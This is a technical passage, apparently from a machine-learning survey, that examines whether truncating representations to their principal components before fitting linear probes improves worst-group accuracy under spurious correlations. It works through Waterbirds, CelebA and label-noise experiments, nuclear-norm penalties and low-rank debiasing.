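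In a linear model, the covariance between component $j$ and the response is $\lambda_j\beta_j$, where $\lambda_j$ is the component's variance and $\beta_j$ is its weight, so the correlation is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_j}\,\beta_j$. If the weights have no preferred direction, components with more variance tend to correlate more strongly with the response. This supports truncation as a default for ordinary prediction, but a spurious feature also correlates with the response in training.

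### Covariate shift and changing correlations

All the guarantees above assume covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the average response to any given input does not. A change in the correlation between bird and background can be a covariate shift, as it is in the example with true weights (1, 0), because the response there depends only on the bird coordinate.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* studies this case with many invariant and spurious features. When the feature matrix allows a unique least-squares solution, unpenalised regression learns no spurious correlation on average over the noise. Ridge regression generally does learn one, because it shrinks the weights along the directions that separate the two kinds of feature. In the two-coordinate example, a ridge penalty that halves the trailing direction's contribution changes the weights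 from (1, 0) to about (0.73, 0.23), while truncation removes that direction and gives (0.5, 0.5).

A probe's representation, however, usually encodes the bird imperfectly. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common, bird and background agree in 90% of training images, and one image is too dark for the network to identify the bird. If the background is water, the bird is a waterbird with probability 0.9 in training, but only 0.5 in test data with balanced groups. The label's probability given the same representation has changed, so this is not a covariate shift in the probe's inputs, even if the full image always determines the label.

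No single $\beta^\star$ then describes both distributions. In the worked two-feature example with $g = 1$, the best least-squares weights are (0.66, 0.22) on the training data and (0.8, 0) when label and background are independent. Let $\beta_S$ and $\beta_T$ be the best weights on the source and target, and let $P_k = V_kV_k^\top$ project onto the kept directions. With unlimited training data, the truncated probe has an excess risk of

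$$(P_k\beta_S - \beta_T)^\top\Sigma_T(P_k\beta_S - \beta_T).$$

Fast convergence doesn't help if the probe converges to the wrong weights. The full-rank probe has an excess risk of 0.083 on the balanced data for any $g$. Truncating to one direction lowers it to 0.0035 when $g = 0.3$, but raises it to 1.2 when $g = 3$.

The condition in Theorem 5 also excludes the case in which truncation removes a spurious feature. If the training-optimal weights on all the discarded components are zero, those components are uncorrelated with the label in training, because the covariance between component $j$ and the label is $\lambda_j\beta_j$. A feature lying entirely in the discarded directions would then also be uncorrelated with the label, so it would not be a linearly useful shortcut. At $g = 0.3$, truncation helps because it violates this condition by deleting a component that predicts the label in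 training. That deletion appears as lost signal in the covariate-shift bound.

Under both kinds of shift, discarding a direction protects the probe from changes along that direction but also removes any invariant feature it contains. The $1/n$ rate does not guarantee accuracy on the target distribution, because it describes convergence to the weights that are best for the training correlation. The theorems also concern squared error on a numerical response, so they do not directly bound worst-group accuracy.

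Theorem 5 is most relevant to nuisances that barely vary in training and do not predict the label there. For example, if almost all the training photographs come from one camera, its colour cast hardly varies and may fall in a trailing direction. When the test photographs come from many cameras, a full-rank probe may react to colour differences because it has fitted noise along that direction. Truncation can prevent this. The theorem is less relevant when a lake appears behind 95% of the waterbirds, because the background then varies widely in training and predicts the label.

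## Measured effects of the truncation rank, and how to choose it

Few experiments truncate a representation before fitting a probe and report worst-group accuracy. The most direct ones use Waterbirds and CelebA and compare a single truncation rank with full rank. There seem to be no comparable tests on MultiNLI, CivilComments or WILDS (a collection of datasets with natural distribution shifts), so there is little direct evidence about text. The most detailed rank sweep is about wrong labels rather than spurious correlations.

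### Worst-group accuracy after truncation

Darbinyan and colleagues took three pretrained networks, without fine-tuning them on Waterbirds, and fitted unregularised probes on all the features and on the first 20 principal components. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* starts from a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on each dataset and keeps four components, which hold about 99% of the variance. Each pair of figures in the table gives accuracy at full rank, then after truncation.

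| Network | Dataset | $k$ | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained | Waterbirds | 20 | 83.1% → 81.7% | 60.2% → 51.3% |
| RegNetY, pretrained | Waterbirds | 20 | 95.2% → 90.7% | 83.5% → 74.6% |
| DINOv2, pretrained | Waterbirds | 20 | 95.9% → 93.7% | 88.5% → 80.6% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Waterbirds | 4 | 89% → 88% | 63% → 66% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | CelebA | 4 | 95% → 95% | 36% → 40% |

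The Waterbirds averages appear to be unweighted averages over the balanced test set, so they are not in-domain accuracies, which would be higher.

Truncating the pretrained networks' representations lowered worst-group accuracy by eight to nine points in every case. The results varied by only one or two points when Darbinyan and colleagues resampled the training set. The RegNetY result is also relevant to the argument that truncation helps by preventing memorisation, because RegNetY has more features than Waterbirds has training images, so a full-rank probe can fit every minority image. A probe with 20 weights has almost no capacity to memorise, but it did worse on the worst group, so any benefit from less memorisation was smaller than the harm from losing information about the birds.

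The gains from truncation with the fine-tuned networks are small compared with the reported spreads, which reach three points on Waterbirds and five on CelebA. Balancing the groups helped far more than truncation. On balanced data, a full-rank probe reached 88% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 83% on CelebA, and a probe on four components reached 89% and 83%. Four components therefore held nearly all the information needed to classify the minority groups, but a probe fitted on biased data gave them the wrong weights. We would expect this if fine-tuning enlarges directions that already mix the label with the background.

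Ye and colleagues varied the rank from 2 to 4,096 components, but they refitted the last layer on data with balanced backgrounds or genders. Their networks combined frozen pretrained features with fine-tuned ones, and they averaged results over six levels of label noise between 0% and 10%. With 64 components, worst-group accuracy was 93.2% on Waterbirds and 94.2% on CelebA, compared with 93.1% and 94.5% with all the features. Fitting the probe was also 3.9 times faster. Truncation therefore compresses features with little loss of accuracy when balanced data is available. These results don't show whether truncation can replace balanced data, because the balancing had already removed most of the benefit of using the spurious feature.

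### Rank sweeps with wrong labels

Wang and Zhang studied the effect of rank in much more detail, on a problem with no spurious attribute. They took 5,000 random training images from CIFAR-10 and computed features with three networks pretrained on ImageNet. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 give 512 features per image, and EfficientNet-B0 gives 1,280. They replaced 0%, 20% or 40% of the training labels with randomly chosen wrong ones, and tested on 10,000 correctly labelled images.

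The ranks were 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 512, with 600, 800, 1,000 and 1,280 added for EfficientNet-B0. Every probe used the same L2 penalty, the default in a common software library. Wang and Zhang repeated each experiment with three random seeds, which changed both the training images and the wrong labels.

With correct labels, full rank was the best choice or within about 0.1 points of the best for all three networks. The table gives the results with wrong labels.

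| Network | Wrong labels | Full rank | Best rank | Accuracy at best rank | Gain from PCA | Gain from random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 73.6% | about 60 | 79.0% | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 64.0% | about 40 | 76.7% | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| VGG-16 | 20% | 70.6% | about 100 | 76.6% | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| VGG-16 | 40% | 60.4% | about 60 | 73.2% | 12.8 | 6.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 20% | 68.3% | about 60 | 86.1% | 17.8 | 11.9 |
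| EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 49.0% | about 60 | 85.0% | 36.0 | 27.0 |

The largest gain took EfficientNet-B0 to within four points of its accuracy with correct labels. The last column shows how much accuracy improved from having fewer weights to fit alone.

To explain the rest, Wang and Zhang measured how much each component separates the classes. For $K$ classes with mean feature vectors $\mu_c$, the between-class signal along component $v_j$ is

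$$s_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} (\mu_c^\top v_j)^2 .$$

The first 40 components held at least 98.5% of this signal in every network, although even the first 60 held only 59–73% of the variance. Later components added little class information but gave the probe more ways to fit wrong labels. Wang and Zhang summarise the trade-off as an informal condition for truncation to help,

$$a\sum_{j>k}s_j < b\,\eta\,(p-k),$$

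where $\eta$ is the share of wrong labels and $a$ and $b$ are unknown positive constants. The left side stands for the signal that truncation discards, and the right side for the noise it stops the probe from fitting. When every label is correct, the right side is zero and truncation cannot help.

The large gains depend on the default penalty. Wang and Zhang also fitted probes on 4,000 of the images and used the other 1,000, with correct labels, to choose the rank and penalty. With EfficientNet-B0 and 40% wrong labels, the default full-rank probe had an accuracy of 50.2%. Choosing the rank by validation raised this to 84.1%, and tuning the penalty as well raised it to 85.3%. A full-rank probe with a tuned penalty reached 85.9%. The tuned full-rank probe had the highest accuracy in all six settings, so Wang and Zhang present the sweep as a way to diagnose overfitting and recommend ordinary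 L2 tuning when clean validation data is available.

Holstege and colleagues give a formula that helps explain why a default penalty can be a poor baseline. Let $v_j$ now be the probe's weight on direction $j$ after rescaling that direction to unit variance, and let $\lambda_j$ be the direction's original variance. The L2 penalty then equals

$$\tau\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies each $\lambda_j$ by 100, which makes the same $\tau$ a hundred times weaker. One default value can therefore work for one network and be far too weak for another. This may explain part of the difference between EfficientNet-B0 and the other two networks.

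The effect was also weaker on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Full rank was still best with 20% wrong labels, and the best truncated probe beat it by only 1.7 points at 40%. The gains were 4.3 points at 60% and 4.6 points at 80%, where full-rank accuracy had fallen to 28.7% and 14.5%, respectively.

Wang and Zhang also fine-tuned the last block of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels, and again found that high or full rank worked best. They conclude that the result for frozen features does not necessarily carry over to fine-tuned ones. However, this is a weak test, because truncation did not help frozen features on CIFAR-100 at that noise level either.

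### Why wrong labels differ from a spurious attribute

Random label errors don't favour any feature. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 in equal numbers, and each one flips with probability $\eta$ regardless of the image. If $\tilde y$ is the possibly wrong label, then

$$\mathbb{E}[x\tilde y] = (1-2\eta)\,\mathbb{E}[xy].$$

The least-squares weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbb{E}[x\tilde y]$, where $\Sigma$ is the feature covariance. With unlimited data, flipping 40% of the labels would therefore shrink all the weights to a fifth of their size but leave their direction, and so every predicted class, unchanged. In a finite sample, the damage comes from chance associations between features and label errors, which more data, a stronger penalty or a lower rank can reduce.

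A spurious attribute changes the direction of the weights. In the worked two-feature example, the full-rank probe relies on the background even with unlimited data. Reducing the number of weights does not correct this unless it happens to remove the direction that encodes the background.

The success of truncation with wrong labels also depended on the class signal being in the leading components, which is harder to check when there are spurious correlations. In Waterbirds, the average waterbird image has much more water than the average landbird image, so the formula for $s_j$ would count the background as class signal. It is better to measure the bird and background information in each component separately. The difference in mean features between the two kinds of bird on the same background measures the bird information, and the difference between the two backgrounds for the same kind of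 bird measures the background information. Both measurements require group labels.

The closest parallel between label noise and spurious correlations is memorisation, since a probe that relies on the background may memorise a waterbird on land as it would a wrongly labelled image. However, only 5% of the Waterbirds training images have a mismatched background, whereas truncation helped on CIFAR-10 when 20–40% of the labels were wrong. The label-noise results are evidence that truncation limits overfitting, but only weak evidence that it would improve worst-group accuracy.

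### Choosing the rank without group labels

A common rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%. In Wang and Zhang's experiments, this would have kept 205 components for ResNet-18, 191 for VGG-16 and 443 for EfficientNet-B0. Those ranks are three to seven times the best rank when 40% of the labels are wrong, but below the best rank for all three networks when the labels are correct. Changing the labels doesn't change the features or their spectrum, so no rule based on the spectrum alone could have chosen well in both cases.

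The same share of variance can also hold very different amounts of class information. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes networks trained on CIFAR-10 images reduced to their first 16 principal components, which hold about 72% of the pixel variance. A standard convolutional network fitted at least 99% of the training images but classified only about 43% of the test images correctly. Broad patterns of light and colour can account for much of the variance in raw pixels. In a pretrained representation, a similar share of the variance can be enough for good accuracy, as it was for ResNet-18 with wrong labels.

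Another rule is to cut where the eigenvalues drop most sharply. The bound from Tang and colleagues partly supports this, since a large gap makes it easier to estimate which directions lie above the cut, but it doesn't show that those directions are invariant. In the earlier four-group example of contrastive learning, the eigenvalues after the constant component were 0.80, 0.60 and 0.48. The largest gap follows the first, so the rule keeps one component. That component encodes the background under one kind of augmentation and the bird under another, although the eigenvalues are the same in both cases.

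In-domain validation uses the labels, but a probe can score well on it by using any feature that predicts them in the training distribution, including a spurious one. If minority groups make up 5% of the validation data, raising their accuracy by 10 points adds only half a point to the average, so a loss of 0.6 points in the majority groups outweighs it. In the worked two-feature example with a small spurious feature ($g = 0.3$), truncation raises worst-group accuracy by seven points but lowers in-domain accuracy by 0.3, so validation would favour full rank.

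The random-feature experiments of Sagawa and colleagues on Waterbirds show the same conflict. With ordinary training, worst-group error hardly depended on the number of features, but average error was lowest, at 4.2%, with 6,000 features. Choosing the size by average validation error would therefore favour a large model and hide the fact that no size worked for the worst group. When groups were reweighted to count equally, worst-group error was lowest with 90 features, but average error still improved with more. In large reweighted models, average error was also lowest with almost no L2 regularisation, while the worst group needed strong regularisation.

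In-domain validation can also choose too few directions. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found a sequence of directions, each predicting the training labels as well as possible while staying perpendicular to the earlier ones. It then fitted a probe along the first $d$ directions, using 2 to 128 images per class from a new distribution. A single direction tended to work best when the new data kept the spurious correlation of Waterbirds or CelebA, but the probe needed more directions and more data when the new data came from the minority groups.

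Their theory explains this pattern. Let $M$ be the number of new images, $w_T$ the best weights for the new distribution and $\Pi_d$ the projection onto the kept directions. Leaving out constants and a term that does not depend on $d$, the bound on excess loss is

$$\lVert (I-\Pi_d)w_T\rVert_2 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{M}} .$$

The first term measures how much of the best probe the projection discards, and the second measures the error from estimating more weights. The first direction is the best single predictor of the training labels, so extra directions add mostly estimation error while the correlation holds. Once the correlation breaks, separating the bird from the background requires some of the discarded directions. These directions are not principal components, so the result does not imply that one principal component is enough, even in-domain.

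### Choosing the rank with group labels

With group labels, we can measure worst-group accuracy on validation data at each rank and choose the rank where it is highest. The candidates should include full rank, and the penalty needs to be tuned separately for each rank. Wang and Zhang's validation procedure worked well because the validation labels were correct even though the training labels were not. For a spurious correlation, the equivalent of correct validation labels is validation data in which every group counts equally.

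Small groups make the choice of rank noisy. The standard Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, including 133 of waterbirds on land. If a probe classifies 80% of those 133 correctly, the standard error is about 3.5 points, which is larger than the effect of truncation on the fine-tuned ResNet-50. Holding out a fifth of the training set instead would leave only about 11 such images and raise the standard error to 12 points. Choosing the best of many ranks also tends to favour one that did well on the validation set by chance, so the final accuracy must be measured on separate test data.

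The standard Waterbirds validation set can also make a method appear to need less information than it does. Like the test set, it has equal numbers of each bird on the two backgrounds. Choosing $k$ by average accuracy on this set therefore uses knowledge of the spurious attribute, even if nobody looks at the group labels. A method described as needing no group information should use validation data with the same correlation as the training set.

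If group labels are available, they may be better used to refit the probe on balanced data than to choose $k$. With the fine-tuned networks, refitting this way helped the worst group far more than truncation did. Truncation could still make the refitted probe more stable or reduce the compute it needs, but the results give little reason to truncate instead of refitting.

### Controls for a rank sweep

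The most important control is a full-rank probe with a tuned L2 penalty, because it reversed the conclusion in Wang and Zhang's experiments. Using the same penalty for every method is not enough, because it can show whether compression helps at that penalty but not whether changing the penalty would help more. *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (2026), which compares ways of compressing frozen features, has this limitation because it keeps the probe's settings identical across methods to isolate the effect of compression. In a study of spurious correlations, the truncated and full-rank probes should also have access to the same validation data, since tuning only one of them with group labels would give it an unfair advantage.

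Comparing PCA with a random projection of equal rank tests whether the choice of directions matters. On average, projecting 2,048 features onto 20 random directions keeps about 1% of the squared length of any given direction, so it shrinks invariant and spurious features equally. If PCA improves worst-group accuracy no more than a random projection does, the benefit comes from fitting fewer weights, and there is no evidence that the trailing directions were especially unreliable.

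A probe fitted only on the discarded directions shows what truncation removes. We can calculate its accuracy in the two-feature example, where it uses only the second principal component.

| Size of spurious feature | Majority groups | Minority groups | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g = 0.3$ | 70.5% | 0.3% | 63.5% |
| $g = 3$ | 70.0% | 99.7% | 73.0% |

At $g = 0.3$, the discarded component is a shortcut that fails on almost every minority example, so removing it helps. At $g = 3$, the component corrects mistakes that the background causes, so removing it does serious harm. Accuracy on the majority groups is nearly the same in both cases, so this control is useful only when we can measure accuracy by group.

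Rotating the features with PCA but keeping every component helps separate the effect of truncation from that of the fitting procedure, because rotation should not change the best achievable fit. Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder with group labels to separate bird information from background information, then applied PCA to the bird part. For RegNetY, keeping 20 components raised worst-group accuracy from 87.4% to 90.4%, but rotation alone raised it to 89.7%. Most of the gain therefore probably came from how the solver behaved on the rotated features. For ResNet-50, rotation alone changed nothing and truncation raised accuracy from 78.7% to 81.7%, which is more convincing evidence that truncation helps.

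The experiment should also use several random seeds, each with a different resample of the training images. Restarting the solver on the same images reveals little about uncertainty, because L2-regularised logistic regression has a single best solution. Recomputing the SVD and refitting the probe on each resample captures the variation in both the directions and the weights. Comparing the truncated and full-rank probes on the same resamples gives a difference for each seed, which is usually less noisy than the difference between two separate averages.

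The evaluation should cover more than one spurious attribute where labels allow it. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing one spurious feature can make a model more sensitive to others, and can lower accuracy even when the spurious feature and the label are balanced. The paper's theory concerns noiseless linear regression with more features than examples, but the same risk applies when truncation removes one shortcut and leaves another.

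### Signs of over-truncation

Truncation lowers accuracy in every group if it discards information useful for classifying all of them. In the earlier example with two invariant features and no spurious one, keeping only one direction lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 98.0% in every group. Training accuracy usually falls too, so a smaller gap between training and test accuracy does not by itself show that truncation helped. The gap also shrinks when a probe becomes too weak to fit either set. In Wang and Zhang's experiments, the gap shrank and test accuracy rose.

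If truncation removes the invariant feature but keeps the spurious one, accuracy barely changes in the majority groups but falls sharply in the minority groups. The pretrained Waterbirds results seem to combine this pattern with a broader loss of accuracy. Waterbirds on land make up 11% of the test set and are usually the worst group. If they were the worst group both before and after truncation, subtracting their contribution from the change in average accuracy shows that accuracy on the other images fell by about 0.5 points for ResNet-50, 1.5 for DINOv2 and 4.0 for RegNetY. The harm to ResNet-50 was therefore mostly confined to the worst group, while 20 components were too few for RegNetY even on the other images.

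When $k$ is far too small, accuracy can fall in some groups but not others, because a probe with almost no useful information predicts the more common class for every image. On Waterbirds, predicting landbird for every image would give 77% in-domain accuracy, with 100% on both landbird groups and 0% on both waterbird groups. On CelebA, predicting "not blond" for every image would give 85% in-domain accuracy. Comparing how often the probe predicts each class with how often that class occurs reveals this failure without group labels.

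The variance that truncation keeps in each group can give an earlier warning. *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness* (2019) describes how PCA can favour one group and ignore another. In the earlier example, where bird and background agree in 95% of images, the leading component holds 95% of the total variance. It keeps all the variance in the majority groups but none in the minority groups, where the bird and background values have opposite signs. A probe on that component therefore gives every minority image the same score, regardless of the bird.

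## Rank penalties in training and truncated weight updates

Truncating a representation before a probe leaves the network unchanged. Other methods lower rank while the network is learning its features, or truncate the change that fine-tuning makes to its weights. Experiments with these methods test the related idea that limiting rank removes spurious features before invariant ones, but they do not test truncated probes.

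### The nuclear norm penalty

Shi, Ming and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization*, fine-tuned a whole network while penalising the singular values of its features. (The same first author led the work on contrastive learning described earlier.) Let $\Phi(X)$ be the matrix of representations for a batch of training inputs, $a$ the weights of the last layer and $\mathcal L$ the average classification loss. The objective is

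$$\min_{a,\Phi}\ \mathcal{L}(a,\Phi) + \lambda\,\lVert\Phi(X)\rVert_*, \qquad \lVert M\rVert_* = \sum_i s_i ,$$

where $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values of $M$. Their sum is the nuclear norm.

The penalty is meant to reduce a matrix's rank, the number of its nonzero singular values. Gradient descent cannot minimise rank directly, because rank stays the same while a singular value shrinks from 2 to 0.01 and changes only when the value reaches zero. The nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, falls steadily as any of them shrinks. For matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1, it is also the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank.

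The matrix $X$ in the four-point example has singular values of 6 and 2, so its rank is 2 and its nuclear norm is 8. To find a matrix $B$ that is close to $X$ but has a smaller nuclear norm, we can minimise $\tfrac12\lVert X-B\rVert_F^2 + 3\lVert B\rVert_*$. The solution subtracts 3 from each singular value, stopping at zero, which leaves 3 and 0. Truncation to one direction would leave 6 and 0. The penalty removes small directions, as truncation does, but also shrinks the large ones.

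With a rank penalty, the network can still change its features during training, and the classification loss rises if it loses useful ones. Training therefore keeps a direction that helps predict the training labels enough to offset its penalty. Truncation before a probe approximates a fixed matrix and keeps directions based only on their variance.

This favours invariant features only if they predict the training labels better than spurious features do. Shi and colleagues' main hypothesis is that spurious features correlate less with the label than invariant ones. This holds in the worked two-feature example for any factor $g$, since the correlation with the label is 0.89 for the invariant entry and 0.72 for the spurious entry. Selecting the entry with the higher correlation would keep the bird even at $g = 3$, where truncation keeps mostly the background. However, if the noise in the invariant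 entry had variance 1 instead of 0.25, its correlation would fall to 0.71, and this selection would keep the background.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the method with two inputs whose magnitudes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The sign of the first always matches the label, while the sign of the second matches it 70% of the time in training and 30% in the test data. The penalty raised test accuracy from 0.76 with ordinary training to 0.94. For a linear boundary through the origin, these accuracies imply that the second input's weight was about 69% of the first's without the penalty and 17% with it.

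Truncating these inputs before fitting a probe would do worse than either. The two inputs have equal variance and a positive covariance, so the leading principal component weights them equally. A probe on that component would classify only 65% of the test data correctly.

### A theorem about bounded rank

Proposition 3 of the same paper compares a limit on rank with an L2 penalty, given unlimited training data. Of the model's $d$ features, $r$ are invariant and the rest are spurious. The product of a feature and the label is positive when the feature points to the right class. For an invariant feature, this product is uniform between 0 and 1. For a spurious feature, it is uniform between 0 and 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\gamma$, and uniform between −1 and 0 otherwise. In the test data, $\gamma$ changes sign. The features are independent given the label, and the score is their weighted sum.

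The limit on rank allows at most $B$ nonzero weights. The proposition has these conditions:

- $1 \le B \le r$
- $3/\sqrt r < \gamma < \tfrac12$
- $d > r + r/\gamma^2$
- $r$ exceeds a constant smaller than 20
- the L2 penalty exceeds a bound of order $\sqrt r\,e^{-\sqrt r/5}$

The best rank-limited model then classifies all the test data correctly, while the best L2-penalised model has an accuracy of at most $e^{-r/10}$. The condition on $\gamma$ requires more than 36 invariant features. With $r = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, there must also be more than 625 spurious features, and the L2-penalised model's accuracy is below 0.005%.

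The rank-limited model uses only the best predictors, the invariant features, each of which always has the right sign. The L2-penalised model uses every feature that correlates with the label. Shi and colleagues show that its weight on each invariant feature is less than $3/(4\gamma)$ times its weight $\beta$ on each spurious one. In the test data, the invariant features therefore add less than $3\beta r/(8\gamma)$ to the average score, while the spurious ones subtract more than $\beta r/\gamma$.

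This result does not support truncating by variance. Every feature in the model has the same variance, and the leading principal component weights each feature roughly by its average value in training. That average is $\tfrac12$ for invariant features and $\gamma$ for spurious ones. In the test data, the invariant features add about $r/4$ to the score and the spurious ones subtract more than $r$, so a probe truncated to that component would misclassify nearly every test example. The theorem also concerns an exact limit on the number of features, not the nuclear norm. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about the data, such as independence and uniform distributions, are strong.

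### Results on DomainBed

DomainBed is a collection of image datasets, each spanning several domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on all but one domain and test on the one left out. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with and without SWAD, a method that averages the network's weights over many training steps. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domains.

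| Dataset | Ordinary training | With nuclear norm | SWAD | SWAD with nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.3% | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 85.6% | 88.1% | 88.5% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 68.1% | 70.6% | 71.3% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 49.6% | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 43.4% | 46.5% | 47.1% |
| Average | 63.3% | 65.0% | 66.9% | 67.8% |

The gains hold across datasets but not in every domain. With ordinary training on PACS, the penalty raised accuracy on paintings from 84.7% to 87.4% but lowered it slightly on the other three domains. The baseline figures come from earlier papers rather than matched runs. Accuracy on an unseen domain is also an average, so it could rise while accuracy in a minority group falls.

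To study the strength of the penalty, Shi and colleagues measured the stable rank of the features,

$$\frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2},$$

which is 40/36, or about 1.1, for the four points. On centred features, it is the quantity that Tang and colleagues call the effective rank in their bound for PCR. Multiplying every feature by a constant does not change it. This matters because a network could also reduce the nuclear norm by shrinking all its features and enlarging its last-layer weights to compensate.

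Stable rank fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty did more than rescale the features. Accuracy on the unseen domain rose as the penalty increased to a moderate level, then fell as it increased further. Shi and colleagues interpret this to mean that a moderate penalty removes spurious features and a stronger one starts to remove invariant features too. They inferred this from the accuracies without measuring which features disappeared. The same pattern could arise if a moderate penalty reduced overfitting and a strong one prevented the network from fitting the classes.

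Without the penalty, the stable rank was around 50 on VLCS, which has 5 classes, and over 100 on DomainNet, which has 345 classes. Stable rank can be much lower than the number of directions along which a representation varies, so these figures don't estimate how many directions a probe needs. For example, a representation with one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1 varies along 101 directions but has a stable rank of 2.

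### Later tests of the nuclear norm

In *Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features*, Zhong, Pan and Lei (2024) tested the nuclear norm at two strengths on four of the DomainBed datasets.

| Strength of penalty | OfficeHome | PACS | Terra Incognita | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 85.2% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| 0.01 | 71.5% | 83.7% | 34.6% | 47.3% |
| 0.1 | 72.2% | 85.5% | 48.6% | 80.0% |

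The stronger penalty gave small gains on all four datasets. Models trained with the weaker penalty, Shi and colleagues' default, had very low accuracy on some domains, including 14% on a VLCS domain where ordinary training reached 81%. A weaker penalty should not hurt accuracy more than a stronger one, so some training runs probably failed. Zhong and colleagues give one figure per domain with no measure of spread, so gains of one or two points are hard to interpret.

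*Elastic Representation* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test for spurious correlations. They argue that a nuclear-norm penalty can keep one invariant feature and drop others that correlate with it. In their Waterbirds example, a network trained with this penalty responds to a bird's head but very little to its wing. They therefore also penalize the squared Frobenius norm of the features. The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained without group weighting.

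| Penalty | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (from earlier papers) | 70.0% | 45.0% | 58.2% |
| L2 penalty on last-layer weights | 78.9% | 44.8% | not tested |
| Frobenius norm of features | 78.0% | 43.9% | 58.9% |
| Nuclear norm of features | 78.8% | 44.1% | 59.3% |
| Both norms of features | 79.8% | 52.6% | 60.5% |

The nuclear norm appears to add nearly nine points on Waterbirds, but an L2 penalty does just as well. The baseline comes from other papers and has an average accuracy of 97.1%, compared with 89–90% in all of Wen and colleagues' own unweighted runs. Differences in training or evaluation may therefore explain much of the gain. On CelebA, the nuclear norm alone does not help. These results give little reason to think low rank itself helps the worst group.

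Wen and colleagues explain the loss of correlated features by analogy with linear regression, where an L1 penalty plays the role of the nuclear norm. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and their unpenalised weights are 0.2 and 1. By their formula, an L1 penalty of 0.36 sets the smaller weight to zero. With an added L2 penalty of 0.5, the L1 penalty must reach 0.82 to do so. But an L2 penalty also helps keep spurious features in the model. In a simulation, adding one reduced the share of invariant features with zero weight from 49% to 35%, and the share of spurious features with zero weight from 68% to 56%.

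### When low rank increases bias

In *Self-supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, Park, Jung and colleagues use low rank for the opposite purpose, to make a network rely on a spurious feature. They measure the effective rank of a representation as the entropy of its singular values,

$$-\sum_i \bar s_i \log \bar s_i, \qquad \bar s_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j} .$$

The entropy is zero when only one singular value is nonzero and largest when all are equal. For the four points, the singular values have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, which give an entropy of 0.56, compared with 0.69 for two equal values. Trailing directions affect entropy more than they affect stable rank because its formula does not square the singular values.

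Park and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the digit, and on CIFAR-10 images whose type of corruption predicted the class. Effective rank fell as these correlations became stronger. The top few singular values were similar to or larger than those of a network trained on unbiased data, but the rest declined much faster. A likely reason is that colour alone classifies most of the training digits, so learning their shapes does little to reduce the loss.

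They then lowered the representation's rank by adding the term $-\sum_{i\ne j} C_{ij}^2$ to the loss, where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between entries $i$ and $j$ of the representation. Minimising this term makes the entries more strongly correlated. As they gave the term more weight, accuracy on minority examples dropped sharply, while accuracy on majority examples was less affected. They also trained a decoder to reconstruct images from the representations. With the rank term, the reconstructed minority digits were blurred and changed into the digit that usually had that colour.

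This bias is useful for finding minority examples. An ordinary network memorises many of them, so they are not among its training errors. On Waterbirds, the low-rank network misclassified 55% of the minority training images, compared with 12% for an ordinary network. Minority images also made up 55% of the low-rank network's errors, compared with 38% of the ordinary network's. Just Train Twice, a method that finds minority examples from the errors of an ordinary network with limited training, reached 49% on both measures.

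The full method trains two encoders without labels, one with the rank term and one without. A linear probe on the biased encoder identifies a set $E$ of misclassified training examples. A second probe, on the ordinary encoder, then minimises

$$\lambda_{up}\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i + \sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\lambda_{up}$ is greater than 1. The table gives accuracy on minority examples in two tasks from UTKFace, a set of face photographs, and one from CelebA.

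| Method | Gender (age spurious) | Race (gender spurious) | Heavy makeup (gender spurious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder (SimCLR) | 36.4% | 56.3% | 46.9% |
| Encoder with rank term | 26.6% | 50.9% | 43.9% |
| Ordinary encoder, upweighting its own errors | 53.0% | 58.3% | 50.1% |
| Ordinary encoder, upweighting the biased encoder's errors | 59.5% | 63.7% | 58.4% |

Upweighting scores five to eight points higher with the biased encoder than without it. Accuracy averaged over majority and minority examples also rose, for example from 66.3% to 70.6% in the first task. These figures are probably optimistic, because Park and colleagues chose which models to report by their test accuracy on minority examples.

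### How both results can hold

Limiting a representation's rank restricts how many directions it uses, but not what each direction encodes. A linear classifier for two classes needs only one direction. In the worked two-feature example, a network could compute the full-rank probe's score and store it as its only feature. The representation would then have rank 1, but the classifier would use the background exactly as before, and its worst-group accuracy would still be 89.9%.

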